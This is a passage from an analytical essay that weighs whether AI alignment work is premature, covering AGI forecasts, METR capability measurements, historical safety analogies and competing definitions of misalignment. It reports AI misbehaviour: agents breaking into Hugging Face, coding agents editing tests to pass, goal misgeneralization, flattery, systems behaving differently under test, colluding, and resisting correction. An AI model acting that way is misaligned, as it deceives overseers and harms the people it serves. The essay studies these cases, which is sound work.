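| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI beats most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | About 40% by 2050 |
| AI Impacts' researchers (2023) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | First general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 |
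| LeCun, as Alliancy reports | Intelligence superior to ours | Not before late 2029 |
| Zvi | AI that can take over all AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

None of these forecasters has a record of correctly predicting when human-level AI would arrive, because it hasn't yet. The short forecasts come disproportionately from people who were already worried about AI, and the most recent ones were made in response to a single report from November. But even the experts' much longer forecast gives a 40% chance of human-level AI within 24 years, close to the illustrative figures in the lead-time example.

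### What the measurements show

METR, the non-profit that wrote the November report, is best known for its "time horizons". It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that it can replace that person for two hours.

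In METR's table of January 2026, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered recent figures by up to 20%. By spring 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. METR considered its tasks too short to measure horizons beyond 16 hours reliably.

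METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and presented the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where the work calls for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

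The horizons have a statistical weakness too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while longer tasks get steadily harder. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth look less impressive, but not the growth since 2025, which took place in the range where longer tasks are harder.

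Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on the index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Scores on some individual tests have risen faster. On the hardest tier of Epoch's FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems, the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

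ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing LeCun's idea of intelligence. He likes a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." The test puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored about half a percent when the test came out in March 2026, and Astra scored 62.7% in September. Astra scored 99.9% with software that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. Screen games are much simpler than physical tasks in a kitchen, but LLMs were expected to do badly at them.

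AI may now also be speeding up its own development. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to internal data, including results from unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which moved so many forecasts, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants and still direct the work.

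Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warns that its estimate rests on easily checked tasks, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace hasn't changed apart from one jump at Claude Mythos, but he thinks the data from unreleased models show otherwise.

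### How sceptics read the same data

In his November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam accepts that the benchmark scores may be accurate but denies that they describe real work. Companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed on their own researchers' tasks. By his reading, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one.

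OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more optimistic picture. It reports that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The difference is mainly due to the success rate required. Agents can handle tasks of roughly two hours if we require success about half the time, but only tasks that take minutes if we require 80%. A manager who can easily check the result might accept 50%, while someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised at a power station would need far more than 80%.

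Part of Naam's gap also arises because METR bases its times on generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full tenfold difference would shrink the gap to a factor of three or four, or about two doublings. At the four-month doubling time in the original METR chart, that is a delay of eight months. Naam's more serious claim is that success on real work is growing much more slowly than the benchmarks predict. If he is right, the delay will lengthen, but he has only a few months of data, from companies that changed their methods during that time.

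Benchmarks can also mislead because scores on a fixed test tend to follow an S-curve, as Zvi points out. They stay near zero while every question is too hard, rise quickly when models reach the level of the questions, and flatten near the top. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows that models passed the level of its games in 2026, but we can't extend the curve to predict when they will run a company.

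The sceptics have the stronger case about human-level AI in LeCun's sense. Models have improved most on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and much less on tasks that require judgment or a body. Nobody knows whether skill at the first kind of task will carry over to the rest. But the argument that alignment is a premature concern depends on human-level AI being far off, and this uncertainty doesn't show that it is.

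### Whether the concern needs AGI at all

In September 2026, LeCun said that only an AI superior to people could bring about the dangers that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of, such as widespread cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Yet Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues argue that an intelligence doesn't need to be general to be extremely useful. A narrow intelligence can also be harmful. An agent that is better than most engineers at finding holes in software can break into computers even if it can't do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without anything that LeCun would call human-level intelligence.

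A permanent loss of human control would take much more. To keep running against people's wishes, a system would need electricity, computers and someone to repair them. As long as robots are clumsier than cats, it would depend on people for all of that, so LeCun's point about the physical world offers some reassurance. That reassurance is limited, because a capable program could hire, deceive or blackmail people to get their help.

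Progress in software might also bring the missing abilities sooner. A system that could do all of AI research could work on robots and world models too. It would need to be good at programming, mathematics and choosing experiments, but it wouldn't need physical skills such as folding laundry. Current models are strong at programming and mathematics but weak at choosing experiments, if METR's judgment tasks are a fair test. That weakness could last for decades or disappear with the next few models.

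The first premise of the prematurity argument is therefore about the wrong milestone. To justify waiting, its supporters must show that agents able to do grave damage through software, or to take over most AI research, are far off. In late 2026, that claim is much harder to defend than the claim that no machine can yet do everything a person can.

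## Whether safety can be studied before the design exists

Even if dangerous AI might arrive soon, it would make sense to wait if nobody could do anything useful yet. LeCun makes this case by comparing AI to aviation. In *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, Kahn (2023) reports him telling journalists in Paris that asking about AI safety today is like asking people in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which nobody had invented yet. In a tweet, LeCun compared current discussions of AI safety to discussions of airliner safety in 1890.

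In a 2024 interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun also offered a more hopeful argument, saying that engineers made turbojets reliable through decades of fine-tuning, without finding a general principle of jet safety. He expects AI to go the same way. Developers will build a system, see it do something unexpected, correct the safeguard that failed and try again, a method engineers call iterative refinement. He called it "ridiculous" to think that we will die if we get the safeguards slightly wrong. When he made a similar argument to TIME, the editors added a note that aviation's trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. People die when engineers work this way, but humanity can survive those losses.

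### Jets and airliners

LeCun chose a poor year for his example, because a turbojet design already existed in 1930. In January of that year Frank Whittle, a 22-year-old officer in the Royal Air Force, applied for a patent on one. The Air Ministry wasn't interested, and Whittle let the patent lapse in 1935 because he couldn't afford the £5 renewal fee. He first ran an engine in April 1937. The first jet aircraft, a German Heinkel with an engine by Hans von Ohain, flew in August 1939.

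A safety engineer in 1930 would have had Whittle's design to study. She could have seen from his drawings that the turbine would spin very fast in very hot gas, and asked what would happen if a blade broke. She couldn't have known which alloys would last, or that the engine would race out of control on its first run because leaked fuel had collected inside it. Whittle found that out as LeCun says engineers do, by running the machine.

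The 1890 version is fairer to LeCun, since nobody had yet made a controlled flight in a powered aeroplane. But useful safety work began soon afterwards. The glider pilot Otto Lilienthal died in a crash in 1896, and the Wright brothers concluded that control was the main unsolved problem of flight. They solved it on gliders by 1902, applied for a patent on their control system in March 1903 and first flew with an engine that December. They could work on control this early because any aeroplane would need steering, though they couldn't have worked on pressurised cabins.

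The history of the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, supports both sides. The Comet entered service in May 1952. In January 1954 one broke up in the air near Elba. The airline grounded its Comets, de Havilland made dozens of changes to cover every cause anyone could think of, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another broke up near Naples. The two crashes killed 56 people.

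Government investigators at Farnborough then put a whole Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered its cabin pressure to imitate flights. The cabin burst after 3,057 cycles, counting the 1,221 flights it had made before the test. Repeated stretching had cracked the metal near the corner of an opening, a process known as fatigue. De Havilland had tested for fatigue, but its engineers had first put their test section under unusually high pressure. This strengthened the metal around the openings, so the section lasted several times longer than the cabins passengers flew in.

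Engineers knew that metal fatigue was dangerous before anyone had flown in a Comet, but they lacked a test they could trust. They had studied fatigue since the 19th century, when it broke railway axles, and Nevil Shute, an aeronautical engineer, published a novel about fatigue in an airliner in 1948. Nobody learned exactly where the Comet was weak until the aircraft existed, and the investigators' findings made later jets safer.

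LeCun also told Fridman that engine makers have no separate group for turbojet safety, because a better turbojet is also a safer one. His comparison leaves out the people outside the company who check its work. The Farnborough investigators didn't work for de Havilland, and regulators today require an engine maker to show that the casing will hold a broken fan blade. Reliability and usefulness go together in a jet engine because no airline wants one that explodes, but other products can please their buyers while harming them or somebody else, as the news feed full of misleading headlines does.

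### Nuclear energy, DNA and the internet

On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read a report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases particles that split others. Russell likes this story because a leading expert was wrong almost at once. It is weaker evidence of how often experts are wrong, because people rarely retell the cases in which experts dismissed something that never came.

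The story better shows what Szilard could do without a design. He patented the idea in 1934 and later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he didn't know which element would work, and nobody could have designed a reactor's controls. That changed when chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938. Within months, physicists found that a small share of the neutrons from split uranium come out seconds late, which gives operators time to adjust a reactor before it goes out of control. Enrico Fermi's team relied on this delay when it started the first reactor in December 1942. Physicists had learned how to control a reactor before one was built, but only after they knew it would run on uranium.

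Biologists were in a similar position with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They had the technique by 1973 but didn't know whether an altered bacterium might spread disease. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. They couldn't measure the risk, so they matched the precautions to their best guess of it, with sealed laboratories for the worst cases and weakened bacteria that would die outside the lab. American authorities relaxed the rules from the late 1970s on, as researchers gained experience and the feared outbreaks didn't happen. Even if the biologists had worried too much, as Hanson might say, the pause was short, the precautions were easy to remove, and the first genetically engineered medicine reached patients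 in 1982.

The internet's designers mostly left security for later. Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn published the basis of its protocols in 1974, for a small network whose users largely trusted one another. Bob Metcalfe had already warned in a memo of December 1973 that outsiders, including two high-school students, were getting into machines on the existing network. The designers could have required better passwords or planned for hostile users, but they couldn't have used public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, because its inventors didn't publish it until 1976. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, spread to thousands of computers. By then many machines depended on the old protocols, and engineers were still adding protection against forged email decades later.

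People on one side or the other of the debate chose all these cases with hindsight, and four or five are too few to show how often early work is useful. Still, they suggest that people can start on a problem once they know some feature that every likely design will share. For example, it was clear early on that aeroplanes would need steering and that networks would have dishonest users. Details such as the shape of the Comet's openings could be studied only once there was a design.

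### What became of early alignment research

Some alignment research is now old enough to check against later AI systems. In June 2016, when LLMs barely existed, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described five problems using an imaginary cleaning robot as the running example. One was reward hacking, or scoring well on the measured objective in a way the designers didn't intend. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera. Developers now have the same problem with LLM agents that tamper with a test instead of writing a program that passes it.

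Learning from human preferences carried over even more directly. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code but easy to recognise. They showed a person pairs of short clips and asked which was better. A neural network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r, so that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B was

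P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The robot then practised whatever raised its score and learned the backflip from about 900 choices.

The paper appeared on 12 June 2017, the same day as the Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, so Christiano's team can't have had that design in mind. Five years later, OpenAI used their method to train LLMs to follow instructions, and raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size. 박 reports that LeCun told his audience in Seoul that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. Learning from human preferences is one of the main ways they do this, so his reassurance depends partly on early alignment research.

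The method also has limits. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun himself says that developers can train a model on common questions but will always miss some unusual ones. The method also works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one, which will get harder as the tasks become more difficult. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, mentions an early program that exploited its reward model in the video game Pong by hitting the ball back and forth forever.

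Turner's own thesis is a good example of work that carried over less well. He wanted to stop an agent from causing side effects, such as kicking a credit card under the fridge on its way across a room, without listing them all in advance. His method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward:

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × change in the agent's ability to pursue other goals.

The method measures this change against doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent should be. An agent that smashes a vase is penalized because it can no longer do anything that requires a vase. The method worked in small grid worlds and in more complex ones based on Conway's Game of Life, even when the other goals were random. But it requires a harmless "do nothing" action and a numerical estimate of how well the agent could pursue each other goal. LLM agents have the same problem with side effects, since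 one working on a company's files can delete the wrong file. But they have no obvious equivalent of those estimates, and the method hasn't become a standard part of LLM training.

More abstract work has had less influence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, spent years studying the mathematics of ideal reasoners, including how a perfectly rational agent should treat uncertainty about logic. LLMs don't reason by those rules. In January 2024 the institute put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

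This record is better than we would expect if safety work without a design were worth little, but not by as much as alignment researchers might like. Christiano's team experimented on the neural networks of 2017 rather than working from theory alone, and those networks turned out to be similar enough to LLMs for the work to carry over. If LeCun is right that world models will replace LLMs, some of today's safety work will end up like Turner's penalty. The work most likely to remain useful is about problems such as badly measured goals, which a machine of almost any design could have.

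### When people can learn from mistakes

Turner sympathises with people who want to wait until we know how to build intelligent machines. Seatbelts came after cars, he writes, and people died because of the delay, but the world didn't end. He replies that nobody can use trial and error on extinction. Nobody could learn from an error that caused extinction, but LeCun expects many smaller errors first. Whether people can learn enough from those depends on whether they notice the failures, survive them and can fix them.

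People may not notice a failure if a system behaves well in tests and badly afterwards. De Havilland's fatigue test gave a false result by accident, but an AI system that could recognise tests might give false results systematically. Turner imagines agents that learn to collude while researchers, who can't read large neural networks, see only that performance is improving. He also imagines thousands of narrow programs competing for people's money and attention until nobody can remove them. This slower failure would involve no sudden leap and no single event, like a plane crash, to investigate. Turner says neither story is likely to come true in detail.

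LeCun's answer in 2023 was testing. Kahn quotes him as confident that people are "not stupid enough" to give vast power to systems they haven't thoroughly tested in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). Three years later he blamed bad sandboxes for the Hugging Face break-in and told Forlini that OpenAI's agents had done exactly what people asked of them. OpenAI hadn't given those agents unlimited power, so he hasn't strictly contradicted himself. The break-in was also the kind of failure he expects, one that people survived and could learn from. But OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July and the company's discovery of its agents' part in it to 20 July. OpenAI is not yet very good at the method LeCun recommends if it needs a week to discover that its own agents were involved in a break-in.

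People could not survive a failure if a system could do enough damage before anyone stopped it. Turner worries about software that can copy itself onto thousands of computers, and notes that computer worms rarely disappear completely. According to TechSpot, LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that a machine as clever as a rat would still run in a data centre with an off switch. He repeated his idea of AI police when speaking to Fridman. They would help if they were different from the rogue machines, but if they ran on copies of the same model they might share its faults, as every early Comet had the same weak cabin.

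Some people who take AI safety seriously are also optimistic on this point. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) claims, deliberately without caveats, that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence and that detection matters more than prevention. These claims fit together because detection is most useful if people survive to act on it.

Correction fails if nobody understands the cause, as when the Comet went back into service in March 1954. It also fails if the damage is permanent. In Turner's example, a factory robot breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its objective. Its designers can quickly rewrite the objective, but the equipment stays broken. A capable agent might also resist correction, depending on what drives machines will have.

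Even an obedient machine may be hard to withdraw. "If you realize it's not safe you just don't build it," LeCun told the BBC. A single company can do that, but Turner points out that if one laboratory decides against releasing a system, the next may choose differently. A model that thousands of firms depend on would be closer to the internet in 1988, which nobody could shut down, than to the Comet, which the British government could ground by withdrawing its certificate.

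LeCun's main answer to all these worries is that progress will be gradual. He told Fridman that the arrival of superintelligence is "not going to be an event", and that developers will build something as clever as a cat or a parrot and work up from there. According to *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, he has called a "hard takeoff", or sudden leap to superintelligence, "utterly impossible". A commenter there agrees that the most extreme version is very unlikely but thinks "utterly impossible" is too strong. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun was still arguing that progress would be gradual.

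If he is right, early failures should be easier to survive, but the steps must also be slow compared with the repairs. Iteration needs

time to notice + time to find the cause + time to fix it < time until a much worse failure is possible.

The Comet airliner took almost five years to fix. The first fatigue crash was in January 1954, a tank test revealed the cause that June, and a redesigned Comet began flying passengers across the Atlantic in October 1958. Engineers could take as long as they needed because a grounded aeroplane doesn't get faster or carry more people. But AI developers replace their best models every few months. If a failure takes even one year to understand, they will have released several newer models by the time they fix it, unless they stop to investigate.

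## What counts as misalignment and what does not

When an AI system does something unwelcome, people may agree on what it did and still disagree on whether it was misaligned, whereas nobody had to argue about whether the Comet airliners had crashed. They may then disagree about the remedy too. A developer who thinks a program is too weak will train it further, while one who thinks it is pursuing the wrong goal may not want to make it more capable.

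Some researchers think "misalignment" has no clear boundary. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment isn't well defined and warns that misalignment may become "a catch-all explanation for failure". Critics mainly complain that nobody has settled what AI should be aligned with, that people can't tell misalignment from bugs, incompetence, misuse or bad security, and that the word implies goals in programs that may have none. LeCun objects instead that the problem isn't unique to AI.

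People who find the word vague can still worry about AI. Großmann thinks AI could severely harm society even if developers aligned every system perfectly, because harm can also come from the way many systems, people and institutions affect one another.

### Aligned with what, and with whom

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could be aligned with. Suppose a man trying to quit smoking tells an AI assistant to repeat last month's grocery order, which included cigarettes.

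- Instructions: the assistant does what he tells it to do, so it orders the cigarettes.
- Expressed intentions: it does what he intends. If he had forgotten that cigarettes were on the list, it leaves them out.
- Revealed preferences: it does what his behaviour shows he prefers. He has bought cigarettes every month for ten years, so it orders them.
- Informed preferences: it does what he would want if he were rational and informed, which probably means no cigarettes.
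- Interests: it does what is objectively best for him, so it may replace the biscuits with vegetables as well.
- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that. It might also check whether the farm that grew the vegetables pays its workers properly.

An assistant that orders the cigarettes is aligned with the man's instructions and habits but not with his interests, so calling it "misaligned" is not very informative unless we also say what it is misaligned with.

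Gabriel finds problems with all six. An AI that follows instructions literally may give people something they don't want, as happened to King Midas when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. An AI that understood intentions would avoid this mistake, but people sometimes intend to harm others. Behaviour is a poor guide to what is good for addicts, or for people whose lives have been so hard that they have learned to want little. A well-informed sadist still wants to hurt people. Stealing may be in somebody's interest, but that doesn't make it right. Values can take all of this into account, but somebody still has to decide whose values count. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) adds that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice, and proposes defining them as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding criteria that are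 merely means to something else.

It is harder still to align a system with several people at once. Suppose three flatmates ask an assistant to book a restaurant, and rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Thai | Pizza | Curry |
| Ben | Pizza | Curry | Thai |
| Carla | Curry | Thai | Pizza |

Two of the three prefer Thai to pizza, two prefer pizza to curry, and two prefer curry to Thai. Whatever the assistant books, a majority would have preferred something else. Großmann cites Peter Eckersley, who used results of this kind to argue that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement.

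What counts as aligned can also change over time. Großmann points out that AI systems may change the values by which people later judge them, for example if daily contact with AI makes people more willing to let it act on its own. The facts can change too. A system might help a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target, and a new pathogen might later turn out to rely on nearly the same binding. Help that was harmless when the company asked for it could then be dangerous.

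Gabriel argues that we need a fair way to choose principles that people with different beliefs can accept, and that we don't have to find the true moral theory. Großmann prefers this to assuming that one set of values is correct, but says it only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. He is right about that, and there is still no agreement on such a process.

How much this matters depends on what we want from alignment. Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist conception, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist one, which seeks the best values for a whole society or the world. The grocery example is hard because it asks for the best order, but no plausible reading of the man's request would let the assistant empty his bank account. People who fear a catastrophe mostly worry about these more obvious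 failures. The minimalist conception is enough for that purpose, though not for a government that wants AI to decide who receives a kidney.

### The "empty signifier" critique

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compares alignment to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term with no fixed meaning that can unite people because each group gives it its own meaning. A candidate who promises "change", for example, may win votes from people who want opposite changes. Laclau was also interested in the power such terms offer, since whoever supplies the meaning gets to speak for everyone else.

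Hardly anyone objects to AI that is "aligned with human values" as long as the phrase stays abstract. But a company needs data to train a model, so it has to decide which behaviour to measure and whose judgment to use. Those decisions give the phrase a specific meaning, though the public may never learn what it is or who chose it.

Kirk and colleagues propose that developers state openly whether they are collecting broad judgments, such as which of two answers a rater prefers, or judgments about specific traits, such as honesty. Developers would also state whether raters must follow a detailed definition or can use their own. A company that gives its raters ten pages on what "harmless" means will treat disagreement among them as error, while one that lets each rater decide may want to study the disagreement.

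This critique works well against slogans but less well against the research itself. Once a team has chosen its raters and written their instructions, "aligned" has a meaning that outsiders can examine and criticise. In proposing their remedy, Kirk and colleagues also assume that researchers can define the word clearly if they try.

Even a narrow target requires choices. In Großmann's example, researchers removing stereotypes from a language program in 2016 deleted the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", because a queen is female by definition. Most people would probably agree with both decisions, but no algorithm could have made them without a human view about which associations are unfair.

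Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, complain that "misalignment" can also be a euphemism. They think the word is too gentle when somebody loses a job because of a biased program. "Discrimination" would also be more informative, because it identifies the kind of harm and suggests which laws may apply, while "misalignment" could describe anything from a biased hiring program to a robot that cheats at a video game.

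### Weakness, misuse and bad security

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, uses the narrower term "intent alignment" to separate misalignment from incompetence. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what we want it to do, and misaligned if it isn't. In one of his examples, an assistant buys apples because it thinks its owner likes them, but she prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned because it was trying to get her what she wanted, and more knowledge would make it better at that without making it more aligned.

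Christiano admits that this definition is imprecise. An assistant that is mistaken about one kind of fruit is clearly trying to help, but one that is wrong about everything its owner wants is hard to distinguish from one that wants something else. A practical test is to correct the assistant and see whether its behavior changes. If it keeps buying apples after its owner has complained four times, it is doubtful that it is trying to please her.

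Google DeepMind's researchers draw the boundary partly by what the system knows. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide the risks into four areas:

- Misuse: a user gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
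- Structural risks: harm comes from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and no single one of them is at fault.

An agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. That would be a mistake, but if the agent knew the line would burn out and overloaded it anyway, it would be misaligned.

The four areas are separated because they need different remedies. Ordinary testing and gradual release help with mistakes, and restricting access helps with misuse, but neither is enough against a system that knows what its developers want and does something else. Engineers who confused the areas would choose the wrong precautions, which is a good answer to the complaint that misalignment is just a new name for old faults.

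Some cases of misalignment are still hard to distinguish from mistakes, because Shah, Irpan and colleagues use "know" so broadly that a model with an "instinctive" bias from its training can count as knowing. They also say that the four areas overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself to another computer. Grey and Segerie (2025) use a similar division in *The AI Risk Spectrum* and report that an analysis of more than 1,600 documented risks found many that didn't fit neatly into one category.

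Bad security and misalignment are separate problems, but one incident can involve both. METR called the July break-in at Hugging Face a misalignment incident. LeCun blames poor containment, but an AI still had to attempt the break-in.

### Objectives that are wrongly specified or wrongly learned

A system can end up with the wrong goal in two ways. One is that its designers specify the wrong objective, which leads to reward hacking, also called "specification gaming". Gabriel mentions an AI system that earned points in a boat-racing game by going in circles and never finished the race.

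In other cases the objective is right but the system learns the wrong one, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video game agent that got a reward only when it collected a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level, as it had learned to do. Both faults can occur in the same system.

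*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a good test for telling a wrongly learned goal from incompetence. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated landscape. During training, a second program that knew the order went ahead of it, and the agent learned to follow. The researchers then changed the conditions in two ways.

In the first test, they turned the agent's view of the landscape upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. In the second, they kept the view normal but replaced the guide with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this guide skilfully around every obstacle. It could see its score but kept losing points, and did worse than if it had stood still.

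The agent failed both times, but only the second failure looks like the pursuit of a goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by three conditions. In a new situation, the system has the abilities that the intended task requires, its behaviour doesn't fit the intended goal, and its behaviour fits some other goal. They count a system as having an ability if a little extra training or a suitable prompt brings it out, though they call this part of the definition provisional.

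The same thing can happen with language models. Researchers gave a large model called Gopher ten examples of simple algebra problems in which it had to ask the user for the values of two unknowns. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" Gopher could do the sum, but it behaved as if it had to ask a question before answering.

Diagnosis can also lead to a remedy. In another of their experiments, an agent collected apples and picked up shields to protect itself from monsters. It had trained only in 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present, and in longer games it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Agents trained in 100-step games had seen what happens after the monsters disappear, and they went back to collecting apples. More varied training fixed the problem without requiring a more capable agent.

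With language models it is often harder to tell a wrong goal from a lack of ability. A chatbot may invent a court case because it doesn't know the law, or because its raters rewarded confident answers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) considers false statements by language models a less clear example of specification gaming than the boat race, and notes that it can be a matter of judgment whether to call them that or "a simple capability failure". One could ask the chatbot the same question in a way that rewards it for admitting ignorance. If it then says it knows of no such case, lack of knowledge wasn't the whole problem.

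### Whether programs have goals

Words like "trying" and "knowing" may seem out of place for a program that predicts text. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that LLMs have the kinds of agency that people attribute to them in certain contexts. Their words may refer to real things, but that doesn't show that LLMs intend to communicate, since the words on a road sign also refer to real things and the sign has no intentions.

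This is a serious objection to definitions that depend on what a system is trying to do. Christiano himself says it is unclear how to apply ideas like intention and motive to AI. A system's goal can't be defined as whatever its training rewarded, because the agent that ran past the coin was rewarded for collecting coins and learned to do something else.

Other definitions don't require inner goals. Shah, Varma and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we can sensibly describe something as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict it. A chess player may play better by treating the computer as if it wants to protect its queen, without believing that it wants anything. By their definition, the agent had the goal of reaching the end of the level if its behaviour amounted to doing that task well, even if it had no desire to do so and no internal representation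 of the goal.

Such claims can be tested. While the coin was at the end of the level, "collect the coin" and "go to the end" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. Moving the coin showed which description was better, and arguing about whether the agent really wanted to reach the end would not have helped.

Some researchers define misalignment entirely by behaviour. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the alignment problem as a difference between a system's observed behaviour and what its designers intended or its users expected. Großmann reports that OpenAI and METR now also use behavioural definitions, which cover unauthorised, deceptive and otherwise unintended actions whether or not they cause harm.

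These definitions avoid questions about machine minds, but they have two drawbacks. If any unintended behaviour counts as misalignment, so does every error by a weak model. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models*, for example, treats false statements by LLMs as a main alignment concern. The definitions also give observers nothing to detect in a system that would misbehave only in a situation nobody has tried yet, such as the agent that behaved perfectly until someone moved the coin.

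The philosopher Joe Carlsmith combines the two approaches. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* reports that he defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises because of problems with a system's objectives. This definition excludes the weak model but again raises the question of what a program's objectives are. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales consider only goals, which they call misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. By their definition, a system could be misaligned for years without doing anything wrong.

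### Five hard cases

These definitions give different answers in cases that are already common or easy to imagine:

- A news feed maximises clicks, which is all its operators wanted, and fills up with rubbish.
- A chatbot praises a hopeless business plan. Its developers wanted honest advice, but raters gave higher scores to flattery.
- A model writes a convincing scam email because a fraudster asked for one. Its developers had trained it to refuse.
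- A weak model mistranslates the dose on a medicine label because it knows too little of the language.
- A coding agent has to make a faulty program pass its tests. It edits the tests and leaves the fault alone.

The table applies five tests for misalignment. A system is misaligned by intent if it isn't trying to do what its operator wants, by behaviour if it does something its designers didn't intend or its users didn't expect, and by knowledge only if it knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent. The fourth column gives the likely fault in the objective, if there is one. The last column uses a concept from *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, under which a system is misaligned if its use creates or worsens undesirable trends in society.

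| Case | Intent | Behaviour | Knowledge | Fault in the objective | Effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
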